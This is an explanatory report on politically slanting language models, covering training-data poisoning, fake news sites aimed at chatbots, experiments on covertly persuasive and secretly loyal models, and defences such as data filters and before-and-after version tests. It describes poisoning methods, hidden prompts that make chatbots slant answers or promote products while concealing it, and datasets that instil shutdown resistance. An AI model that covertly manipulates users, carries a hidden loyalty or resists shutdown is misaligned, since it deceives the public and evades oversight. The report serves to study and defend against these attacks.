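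Some suppliers have a model rewrite web text before using it for training. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of the claims designed to change what a model favours. An ordinary sentence arguing that a rent cap destroys homes would presumably survive rewriting more easily than a string of odd characters.

### How much of the effect reaches the finished model

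Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments change a model by pretraining models of five sizes on text that included a small share of one-sided opinions about pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models did so slightly more than half the time.

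These are the increases, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens:

| Model size (weights) | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

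Planted comments clearly influenced the models during pretraining, but clean instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in the two largest models. The remaining effect in those two is hard to distinguish from noise, because the researchers tested each pair of companies with only 20 new statements. The planted text in the table was formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a supplier could easily filter out. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make the text read more like an ordinary comment, the effect in the two largest models almost disappeared after instruction tuning.

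The experiment's results also fit the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, so some runs had similar amounts of planted text at very different rates. The 65-million-weight model, at a rate of 0.01 per cent, was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and its preference moved by 9.5 points before instruction tuning. The 709-million-weight model, at 0.001 per cent, was trained on about 284,000, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. However, the two models also differ in size, which may have affected the comparison.

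Even the lowest rate required far more than 250 comments in the largest model. That model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.001 per cent is roughly 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length the researchers used. At the survival rates they measured, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many into the training set. Those 10,000 comments would produce a shift of 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points after it. Planting a preference through comments looks much harder than planting a gibberish trigger.

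Waight and colleagues found a more durable effect. Their Llama model still favoured the Chinese government after instruction tuning, and their audits of commercial models found more slant in the larger ones. Differences between the studies could explain why the effect was more durable. Waight and colleagues added their documents at the end of pretraining and tuned the model in English but questioned it in Chinese, so the tuning may have barely changed the associations the questions drew on. Graf and colleagues scattered their text throughout pretraining and used only English. State media also supplies far more text than a comment campaign could, with the same phrases appearing on millions of pages.

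Neither study establishes how comments could affect answers about a policy, because the comment experiment tested only preferences between companies, in models far smaller than those governments buy. Graf and colleagues note that smaller languages may be more exposed, because an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of what is online in those languages.

### Fake local news and live search

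People are already writing political text for chatbots to find. In October 2026, CyberScoop reported that VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, had found a network of fake local news sites. The network typically runs five or six sites in each of 14 states, with names such as "Wolverine State Report", and the sites cite one another as if they were independent. Their pages hardly resemble journalism and repeat hundreds of times, with small variations, that a certain candidate is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing, taxes or some other issue. The sites also explicitly allow the major American AI companies' crawlers to copy them. VisionHeight has not identified who is behind them.

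The evidence concerns live search, although CyberScoop describes the sites as designed to "train" chatbots. VisionHeight mostly examined the AI answers that Google shows with its search results, and it confirmed that Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, had cited one of the sites as its first source. Neither finding shows that the text had entered a model's weights. Training would also have been too slow to influence an election a few weeks away. The pages could still enter later training sets, although filters like those Graf and colleagues tested might remove such repetitive text.

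There is better evidence that a Russian operation has reached the raw material for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, found pages in Common Crawl from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network's purpose is to shape what language models produce. Inclusion in the archive is only an early step towards training, however, and in Graf and colleagues' test the filters removed about 95 per cent of the pages that reached them.

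According to the national security site Lawfare, the ratings company NewsGuard found in July 2024 that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from another Russian operation 31.75 per cent of the time. Some of those claims came from fake local papers such as the "Boston Times". Such counts do not show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through a search while answering.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, doubt that flooding the web explains much of why chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites. Their small study found little evidence that Russian operations had manipulated the chatbots, and they attribute the references to gaps in the available information. When reliable outlets have written almost nothing on a question, a search may return little except propaganda.

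Legitimate sites benefit from the same gaps. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, a small site about candidates that its founder built with AI agents and intended partly for chatbots. In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 per cent. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for the Missouri state legislature, published a page of questions and answers about himself and later found that chatbots linked his background to his policies, according to *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (The New York Times, 2026). Lloyd's page uses much the same technique as the fake news sites, but its readers can see who wrote it.

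The web is likely to contain little about a newly introduced bill. In the first days after a rent cap is proposed, a search might find only the bill itself, a press release and a few news stories, so a lobby group that publishes a dozen well-prepared pages could supply much of what a chatbot retrieves. Even if the housing ministry limits its public chatbot to official pages, its officials may ask a general-purpose assistant that searches the open web about the bill and copy the answer into a briefing.

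## What slanted answers do to the people who read them

A tenant who reads a slanted answer about a bill on rents may change their mind, or may forget the answer by evening. An official who copies the same answer into a briefing passes the slant on, even without believing it. Researchers have measured a good deal about how slanted answers affect readers like the tenant, but very little about what happens when officials reuse them.

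### Models that argue openly

Most experiments test models meant to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest, in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position, then compared participants' agreement with that position, on a scale of 0 to 100, with that of a control group. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

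These conversations lasted nine minutes on average, whereas a tenant may read only one answer. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than the messages, which implies that a message alone moved opinion by about 7 points. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also reports that short texts influenced attitudes on health subjects such as raw milk and fluoride in drinking water.

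The persuasion came mostly from facts. Instructing the model to supply information and evidence worked better than any other strategy Hackenburg and colleagues tried, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A chatbot that mentions the 5 per cent fall in new homes but leaves out the €40 saving also controls which facts the reader gets. However, it supplies only one or two, while GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information.

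### Slants that nobody announces

Readers can recognise an argument and resist it. They may be less resistant to an answer that seems only to inform, but such an answer is also less forceful. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this second case in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They told 299 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, only that the study would involve using AI language models. Hidden text added to each message made GPT-3.5 answer as a liberal, a conservative or a neutral assistant.

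In one task, participants acted as mayors dividing a budget among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and could revise the division after discussing it with the model. Democrats who used the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who used the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education.

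The other task covered obscure subjects, such as a federal wildlife law from 1900. The conservative model shifted Democrats on every type of subject. The liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one on subjects that liberals usually support, because the neutral model had already moved people that way.

Fisher and colleagues classified the budget conversations and found that the three versions of the model used much the same persuasion techniques but differed clearly in framing. The conservative model's answers put more emphasis on security, for example. This is the best evidence that a change of emphasis can alter a decision about public money. The slant was strong, though, and 48 per cent of participants asked the model directly for its opinion on the budget.

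In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did not instruct the model to persuade. They had 616 people in the UK either hold a spoken conversation with GPT-4o about feminism or record their own views. When told to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, the model moved opinion 0.96 points in that direction on an 11-point scale, compared with only 0.38 points the other way when told to maintain that it has gone too far. With no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

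An attacker may influence readers more with a slant that agrees with the base model's leaning than with one that opposes it. But Frantzi and colleagues caution that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position. Participants rated the three versions about equally persuasive, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much the model had changed their views.

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), Wise, Zhou and colleagues set out to test the effect of framing alone. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with chatbots that, by their account, used the same facts but appealed to different values. But the prompts also told two of the three chatbots to convince the user. Only the chatbot arguing for more spending had a significantly different effect from the neutral one, by 0.43 points on an eight-point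 scale. Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out. The results don't show that framing alone is enough to influence people.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Officials often use a model to draft text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some received sentence-by-sentence suggestions from a GPT-3 assistant with hidden prompts to favour one side or the other. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which researchers usually call a small effect.

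The posts themselves shifted by half a standard deviation. The assistant changed what people wrote more than what they thought, so an official can send out a slanted draft without having changed their mind. People who wrote quickly produced more slanted posts, but the effect persisted among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

Jakesch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but the resulting models did not express the intended opinion consistently. A later study, published in March 2026, covered the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions. It too found that biased suggestions can shift people's views, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

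### Whether noticing helps

A chatbot that hides its attempts to persuade people still influences them, but less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When a chatbot had instructions to promote those titles, 61.2 per cent of people chose one. When it also had instructions to hide what it was doing, 40.7 per cent did. Chance alone would produce 20 per cent, so concealment roughly halved the effect.

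Another group used a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Of these people, 26.8 per cent chose a sponsored book, not significantly more than the 22.4 per cent who did so with an ordinary search page. Choosing a book is very different from judging a bill, but if policy answers work the same way, moving the lost homes to the top would have less effect than changing how the answer describes them.

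Noticing a slant seems to offer little protection. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who did not, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In the book experiment, the share choosing a promoted title fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent when participants saw a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label, and that difference could be due to chance.

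| Experiment | What the model had to do | Who noticed a slant | When researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuade | The model argued its side openly | At once, and after a month for GPT-4o |
| Fisher and colleagues | Answer as a partisan | 54% | At once |
| Frantzi and colleagues | Hold a position | Not asked | At once |
| Wise and colleagues | Persuade by appealing to values | Not reported | At once |
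| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggest one-sided sentences | 10% of those who agreed with it, 30% of those who did not | At once |
| Salvi and colleagues | Promote products covertly | 14.6% | At once |

The last column is the weakest part of this evidence because lasting effects have been measured only for models that argued openly. Nobody knows whether the effects of an unnoticed slant fade faster or more slowly.

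### Official authority and a shared source

People discount a model that they think is against them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic belief that they held but most academic economists reject. The six beliefs included the view that rent control is beneficial. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale of 0 to 4 among people given no warning about bias, and by 0.86, or 28 per cent less, among those who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Every group had a conversation, so part of the 1.20 may be ordinary drift in people's answers, in which case the warning removed more than 28 per cent of the real effect.

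A government chatbot carries a ministry's name and links to official pages, which can reassure readers rather than warn them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys and experiments, describes research in which people's trust in their government carried over to its AI systems. If so, the ministry's name would strengthen a slant's effect on citizens who trust the government and weaken it on those who do not.

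When everyone relies on the same source, its errors also don't cancel out. If a thousand tenants ask a thousand advisers about the rent cap, some advisers will lean one way and some the other, but if the tenants all ask one chatbot, its slant pushes them all in the same direction. *IssueBench* (2025), a large set of test prompts on political issues, is based on a similar concern that a consistent tendency in one popular model could sway opinion across a society.

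### From a summary to a decision

Officials who never intended to take a side can pass slanted summaries to a minister. Summarising changes emphasis even when nobody has tampered with the model. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models' news summaries contained framing more often than summaries written by people, including on science and public health.

An official who could check a summary against its sources may not do so. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews research on automated advice in aviation, medicine and the armed forces, and notes that people skip independent checks most when their mental load is heavy. A housing official who has an afternoon to condense 30,000 consultation replies is under that kind of load. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites a study in which experts accepted a model's suggestions with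 little revision.

The ministry may also reuse wording from the finished briefing in a press release or on a page of its website. The public chatbot could then retrieve that page and repeat the slant, even after the ministry had replaced the model that wrote the briefing.

### How large the effect could be

A sceptic can point out that political messages rarely have much effect. Even *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a set of 59 randomised experiments that found political advertising to have small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Citizens also hear about a rent bill from newspapers, parties, unions and neighbours. Most tenants will never ask the ministry anything, whereas participants in experiments have to talk to the model.

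A rough calculation supports the sceptic as far as general public opinion is concerned. The average shift across the population is

$$\Delta = u \times s \times e \times r$$

where u is the share of people who ask the chatbot about the bill, s the share of answers that are slanted, e the effect of one slanted answer on its reader and r the fraction of the effect that lasts. Suppose one adult in ten asks, and 40 per cent of the answers are slanted, roughly as in the Biden poisoning experiment. Suppose too that each slanted answer moves its reader by 7 points, like the 200-word messages, and that 40 per cent of this remains after a month. Average agreement with the bill then moves by about 0.11 points out of 100. Even that is probably too high, because the messages were written to persuade.

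People may see slanted answers repeatedly, and they may have few other sources of information about a new bill. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment on judging emotions in faces. People changed their answer in about a third of the trials where a biased AI disagreed with them, and their own judgements became more biased over time. Judging faces is different from judging policies, but the result suggests that small influences can accumulate.

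Slanted answers can change policy without shifting public opinion. If six people decide what the ministry recommends and all of them read the same slanted summary, the effect isn't diluted by people who never saw it. A slant in an internal tool with a few hundred users could therefore matter more than the same slant in a public chatbot with a million.

That route also has the least evidence. No published experiment appears to have tested civil servants, or a chatbot that participants believed to be the government's. The experiments above used prompts to slant their models, so none traced a slant from poisoned training data to a reader's opinion. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compared models' reasoning with the official explanations of Romanian bills, argues that most tests of political bias use abstract quizzes far removed from legislative work.

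No study has tested whether a slanted summary changes an official's recommendation. The closest is Fisher and colleagues' experiment, in which members of the public played mayors, but they had no source documents, colleagues or responsibility for the result. A direct test would give officials the same consultation replies and a deadline, randomly assign each a summary from a clean or a poisoned model, and have judges who don't know which model was used compare the recommendations. It should also record how many officials opened the original replies.

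## Finding poisoned examples in the training data

An agency that holds its own training set can search it for poisoned examples before training a model on it. This is hard because a politically poisoned example looks much like a legitimate one. Each detection method therefore relies on an indirect sign.

| Method | What it takes in | What it flags | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality scoring | Each question with its answer | Answers that fit their questions badly | One-sided answers that still fit |
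| Review by another model | Each example, plus a description of what to look for | Content that matches the description | Mild content, and anything the description leaves out |
| Word-frequency check | Word counts for the training set and for a comparison set | Words that are unusually common | A slant made of ordinary words |
| Clustering | A numerical summary of each example | Groups that differ from the rest | Poison that resembles honest answers on the same subject |
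| Comparison of political content | A political label for each example | An unexpected amount or balance of political text | Small attacks, and framing that looks neutral |

### Scoring each answer for quality

Yan and colleagues tested a quality filter against their own virtual prompt injection attack. ChatGPT read each question and scored its answer, and the filter deleted every example that scored below a fixed threshold. The rating prompt and threshold came from AlpaGasus, an earlier project that used them to select good training data, not to find attacks.

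The filter works because the poisoned answer follows a hidden instruction that is left out of the training example, so the answer doesn't match the question. For example, an answer that only lists the faults of Biden's health plan looks like a poor response to a question that asks for an analysis of the plan.

After filtering, the negative slant about Biden and both slants about OpenAI fell to about the level of an unpoisoned model. Filtering weakened but did not stop the attacks that made the model praise Biden or slant its answers about abortion. The table compares these results with how much slanting lowered the quality of answers. Its second column shows the drop, on a ten-point scale, when Yan and colleagues told text-davinci-003, which wrote the poisoned answers, to slant its replies to their test questions. The other figures follow from the size and poisoning rate of each filtered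 dataset.

| Planted slant | Quality lost by slanting | Poisoned examples left, out of 520 | Share of poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 99% |
| Against Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 97% |
| For OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 98% |
| Against abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 88% |
| For abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 84% |
| For Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 80% |

The last column overstates how well the filter worked, because the filter also deleted about 82 per cent of the honest examples, keeping only about 9,200 of the 52,002 in the original set. Deleting 82 per cent at random would have removed about 82 per cent of the poison, so the filter was no better than chance at finding praise of Biden. The poisoning rate in that dataset rose from 1 to 1.14 per cent. The 106 poisoned examples that remained were twice as many as Yan and colleagues had needed to turn 40 per cent of answers about Biden negative.

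The filter worked best where slanting damaged the answers most, which supports the mismatch explanation. Praise of Biden and support for abortion did the least damage, and the filter missed the most poison in those two cases. A slanted answer about a rent cap could be even harder to find, because an answer that puts the lost homes before the monthly saving still answers the tenant's question and may lose no quality.

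An agency that cannot find the poisoned examples can dilute them by adding honest examples on the same subject. With about 260 poisoned examples and no added honest ones, 44.5 per cent of the model's answers about Biden were negative. Adding 260 honest examples cut this to 21.5 per cent, and adding 520 cut it to 13 per cent. Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can cover every controversial subject this way, but a housing ministry knows which housing bills parliament is debating and could write a few hundred careful answers about each.

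### Asking another model to read the data

A reviewing model can look for things that a quality score ignores if it is told what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage users with extreme views to commit acts such as political violence for the benefit of one politician. They then tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, could pick out the poisoned conversations. Haiku rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training mix from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

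At a poisoning rate of 12.5 per cent, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The figure was 3 of 5 at 6.25 per cent and 1 of 3 at 3.125 per cent. Lamerton and Roger consider searching the training data a primary line of defence, since one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, whereas their audits of the finished models mostly failed.

These counts are so small that the apparent decline could be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 36 to 92 per cent for 5 out of 7, and about 6 to 79 per cent for 1 out of 3. The test measured how many of Haiku's flags were correct, but not how many poisoned conversations it missed. A random 100 conversations from the first mix should include 12 or 13 poisoned ones, but only 5 poisoned ones got the highest rating.

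The planted content was also extreme. Encouragement of terrorism is an obvious thing to flag when a model is screening for concerning material, but there is little reason to flag an accurate paragraph that mentions lost homes before it mentions savings. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks may evade this kind of monitoring.

Random sampling would be a poor way for the ministry to find 50 poisoned examples among 20,000. A sample of 100 would contain none of them 78 per cent of the time. The ministry would need to draw nearly 1,200 examples for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it. Having a model read all 20,000 is more sensible.

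Checking examples against more criteria does not guarantee better detection. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign ones from a maths dataset. A reviewing model checked each example for relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, confidentiality and respect for safeguards. They also tried three detectors that look for anomalous text. All had limited success, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The attack aimed to extract private data rather than slant answers, but its examples also looked like ordinary material on the subject.

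A ministry could give the reviewer a more specific task, such as checking whether each answer about the rent bill includes both of the ministry's estimates, each with a figure and a source. None of these studies tested such a reviewer on poisoned policy answers.

### The cost of false alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest examples and catches 80 per cent of poisoned ones. In a dataset with 50,000 honest examples and 50 poisoned ones, it returns 500 false flags and 40 true ones. The share of flags that are correct is

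$$\frac{40}{40 + 500} \approx 7.4\%$$

An official checking the flagged examples would have to read an average of 13 or 14 for each poisoned one, and might not recognise it. Another ten poisoned examples would not be flagged.

Real filters can have higher error rates. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on a clean dataset and measured false-alarm rates of 3.6 per cent for a word-frequency check and 7.8 per cent for a reviewing model. On 50,000 clean examples, those rates would produce 1,800 and 3,900 false flags. Both filters caught every poisoned example in a conventional attack that used an odd trigger word, but a filter that does perfectly on such an easy test can still produce more false flags than reviewers can check.

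False alarms matter less if the agency only wants a cleaner dataset. It can delete all 540 flagged examples without reading them and lose 1 per cent of its honest data. But the false alarms may be concentrated on contested subjects, such as rent. Deleting many honest answers about rent would leave fewer to dilute the poisoned ones that the filter missed. False alarms are a bigger problem for an agency that wants to prove that a contractor tampered with the data, because more than nine in ten of the flagged examples are innocent.

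Sorting the examples by subject first would help. Suppose the dataset contains 450 honest answers about the rent bill and all 50 poisoned ones. The same filter, run on only these 500, would flag 40 of the poisoned answers and four or five of the honest ones, so about 90 per cent of its flags would be correct. This assumes that the agency has guessed the attacker's subject, and that the filter still wrongly flags only 1 per cent of honest answers when the subject is contested, which is optimistic.

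### Unusual words and clusters

Word-frequency checks suit attacks that rely on a particular trigger word. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes one for models that sort text into classes, such as positive and negative. The check first discards common words such as "and" and "at". For each remaining word w, it compares how often the word appears in the class that the attacker may be targeting with how often it appears in the others:

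$$R(w) = \frac{P(w \mid \text{target class})}{P(w \mid \text{other classes})}$$

The tester then inserts each of the words with the highest ratios into examples from the other classes. If a word changes the trained model's classification of a large proportion of them, it is probably a trigger. The study's triggers included "Seriously" and "Xylophone".

The ministry's training set has no such classes, and when the trigger is a subject, words such as "rent" and "cap" are common in the relevant answers even without poisoning. An adapted check could compare word counts in the contractor's rent answers with those in older replies by ministry staff. This might show that "restrict" had replaced "protect", but it would miss an attack that only changed the order of the facts, because the word counts would be the same.

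Clustering sorts examples into groups by a numerical summary of each one instead of by their words. *ProtegoFed* (2026) uses each example's gradient, the numbers that describe how training on that example would change the model's weights. It splits the gradient into frequency components, much as an audio program splits a sound into tones, because poisoned and clean examples tend to differ in these components. It then compresses the result and clusters the examples.

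*ProtegoFed* is for organisations that train a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation first groups its own examples. A second round compares the groups across organisations and finds a common centre, and each organisation treats its group around that centre as clean. This should help when one participant's data contain so much poison that it looks normal there. An agency with several contractors could use the same idea if it had recorded who supplied each example.

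Clustering is more promising for a behaviour that differs sharply from the rest of the training. A slanted answer about rent teaches a model almost the same things as an honest one, including subject, length and tone, so both could fall into one group. The software might also separate all the answers about the rent bill from those about boilers and forms, and flag the honest ones along with the slanted ones.

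### Comparing the dataset with its expected political content

A few dozen slanted answers might show up in a total even if none looks suspicious alone, but the agency has to know what total is normal. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, provide a baseline for open, mostly English datasets. They used two language models to label documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, 5.4 per cent of documents in the pretraining datasets leaned left or right, compared with about 2.5 per cent in two datasets for instruction and preference training. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one, so a lean in a training set is not by itself evidence of an attack.

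Counting all the political documents in a dataset is too crude a method to reveal 50 poisoned examples among 20,000. Political documents made up 2.63 per cent of the instruction-tuning dataset and 2.30 per cent of the preference dataset. In a set of 20,000, that difference amounts to 66 examples, which is more than the 50 poisoned ones.

Counting by subject is more sensitive. For each policy area, Ceron and colleagues calculated

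$$\text{stance} = \frac{S - O}{S + O}$$

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. Suppose the ministry's set contains 450 honest answers about the rent bill, half leaning each way. The score is 0, and 50 hostile answers move it to −0.10, which an auditor could easily dismiss. With only ten honest answers, the same 50 would move it to −0.83.

The labels are uncertain. Two people who labelled 200 documents for the study agreed well on environmental protection (0.89) but only moderately on restrictive financial policy (0.48), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The left-right classifier missed 41 per cent of left-leaning news articles and 25 per cent of right-leaning ones. It would probably also label an answer about rent as neutral if the answer mentioned both sides but gave a figure for only one.

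A clear political lean in the training data deserves attention. Across eight policy areas, Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances in the training data and those of the resulting models. They stress that this association does not prove that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Draganov and colleagues planted favourable sentiment in training data, and data-level defences did not remove it, so filtering alone is not enough. Another approach is to predict what a model would learn from the whole dataset, even if no single example looks suspicious.

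People are poor at spotting poisoned training data. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers datasets that look ordinary but change how a model trained on them behaves on other subjects. Participants tried to pick each dataset's effect from a list of eight behaviours. Four failed an attention check and were excluded. The other 21 were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which was that high because many datasets had several of the listed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, scored 86 per cent.

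Much of the model's score came from one answer, resistance to shutdown, which was correct for two thirds of the datasets. If only each dataset's intended effect counts as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing. A model may therefore be better than an expert at identifying a dataset's effect, but Ye and colleagues gave the model a list of possible effects, which an agency would not have.

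Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, make predictions from a model's internal activity instead. They run the training examples through the untrained-on model, meaning the model as it was before fine-tuning, and average its activations in each layer l to get a summary h. Then they ask the same model test questions while adding that summary to its activations a:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

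The number α sets the strength of the push. If the answers change, training on the data may change them in the same direction. The method takes about 20 per cent of the computing time needed to fine-tune and test the model.

Fine-tuning on one dataset raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader from 9.4 to 98.4 per cent. The method predicted a rise to only 22 per cent. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o predicted nothing. The method also correctly predicted increased preferences for pandas and the UK, but it predicted a rise for New York City when that preference collapsed.

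An agency would find the method harder to use than these results suggest. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but an agency could not know which value was best without training the model. The agency would also need to know what to ask about. Every example in the test datasets came from the biased source, while the ministry's 50 examples would be scattered among thousands of clean ones.

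### Putting the lesson into words

A method from September 2026 needs no list of suspected effects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a written instruction that would make a model produce the answers in the dataset. In mathematical terms, they look for the system prompt s that minimises

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log p(y \mid x, s)$$

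where each x is a question and each y its answer in the dataset. If a model wrote the answers under a hidden instruction, then in theory no other instruction predicts that model's answers better.

Trying every possible sentence is impossible, so the method, SALVE, works in stages. It first replaces the system prompt with a block of numbers and adjusts them until the model predicts the dataset well, without changing the model's weights. It then has the model write out this numerical prompt in ordinary language. The model proposes many versions of each sentence, and SALVE keeps those that best predict the data before moving on to the next sentence.

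The main test used number sequences generated by a model instructed to love a certain animal. Readers cannot see the preference in the numbers, but training another model on them can pass it on. SALVE produced a description that named the animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The best existing method did so in 7, and the others in none.

When Hu and colleagues diluted these sequences with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same dilution at which training began to affect a model's preference. They also tested SALVE on real preference data that they had selected to make models flattering or malicious. For almost all of the five models, at least one of three attempts produced a description from which another model could usually identify the trait. Descriptions of randomly selected data almost never revealed the trait.

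This method seems well suited to virtual prompt injection, because the attack's poisoned answers also follow an instruction that is missing from the examples. But Hu and colleagues did not test it on this attack. They used only datasets built to have a hidden effect, and mostly studied preferences for animals. The method's descriptions can also contain invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in one description of the flattery data.

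A single instruction may also describe only a dataset's most noticeable effect. For the ministry's 20,000 examples, that would probably be something like "answer housing questions politely and cite official pages". Hu and colleagues suggest dividing a dataset into parts and describing each separately, so the ministry could run SALVE on the answers about the rent bill alone. If those were 50 poisoned answers and only ten honest ones, the best description might well be an instruction to stress the lost homes. With 450 honest answers instead of ten, a neutral description would probably fit better, and it could omit the slant.

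## Measuring whether an update has changed a model's political slant

A ministry that cannot find poisoned examples in its training data can still test how training changed the model. In a version comparison, a tester asks the model the same questions before and after an update and checks whether the answers have shifted. This requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so an agency can test a supplier's model without seeing its weights or training data.

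The test needs the old version, which a supplier may withdraw soon after replacing it. An agency should therefore collect and store answers from the current version before each update.

### From questions to a result

If the housing ministry's contractor delivers a new adapter, the tester keeps everything else the same, including the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the settings that control randomness. If an update changes several parts of the service at once, the tester can first compare the complete old and new versions, then swap the parts one at a time to find which one changed the answers.

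The next step is to choose topics. These should include the bills before parliament and related subjects that a slant might spread to, such as energy prices and minimum wages. They should also include some subjects with no political content, such as how to report a broken boiler.

For each topic, the tester writes matched questions from opposing sides. For a rent cap bill, a supporter might ask how the cap will protect tenants, and an opponent might ask how it will hurt small landlords. Other questions should ask neutrally what the bill would do, because a poisoned model might produce equally strong arguments for either side on request and still give slanted answers to ordinary questions. The tester must put identically worded questions to the model before and after the update.

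The tester then asks each question many times, starting a new conversation each time, and mixes the answers from both versions in random order. The judge, whether a person or another model, should not know which version wrote which answer. The judge records each answer's stance and tone, what it leaves out, and whether it is a refusal. Narrow questions, such as whether the answer gives both of the ministry's estimates with a figure for each, and which comes first, leave less room for opinion than a general impression does. The tester should define these measures before seeing any answers, to avoid picking whichever one happened to change.

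The last step is to test the difference. If each version gave n answers, and the shares of slanted ones are p_old and p_new, the tester calculates

$$z = \frac{p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

where p̄ is the average of the two shares. If the update changed nothing, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time.

### Why nobody has to define neutrality first

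In a 2025 policy brief, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued that an AI system cannot be truly politically neutral. Every answer has to put some fact first, and even giving both sides equal space is a choice that misleads if the evidence favours one of them. The brief recommends approximating neutrality, for example by presenting several reasonable views or being open about a system's leanings.

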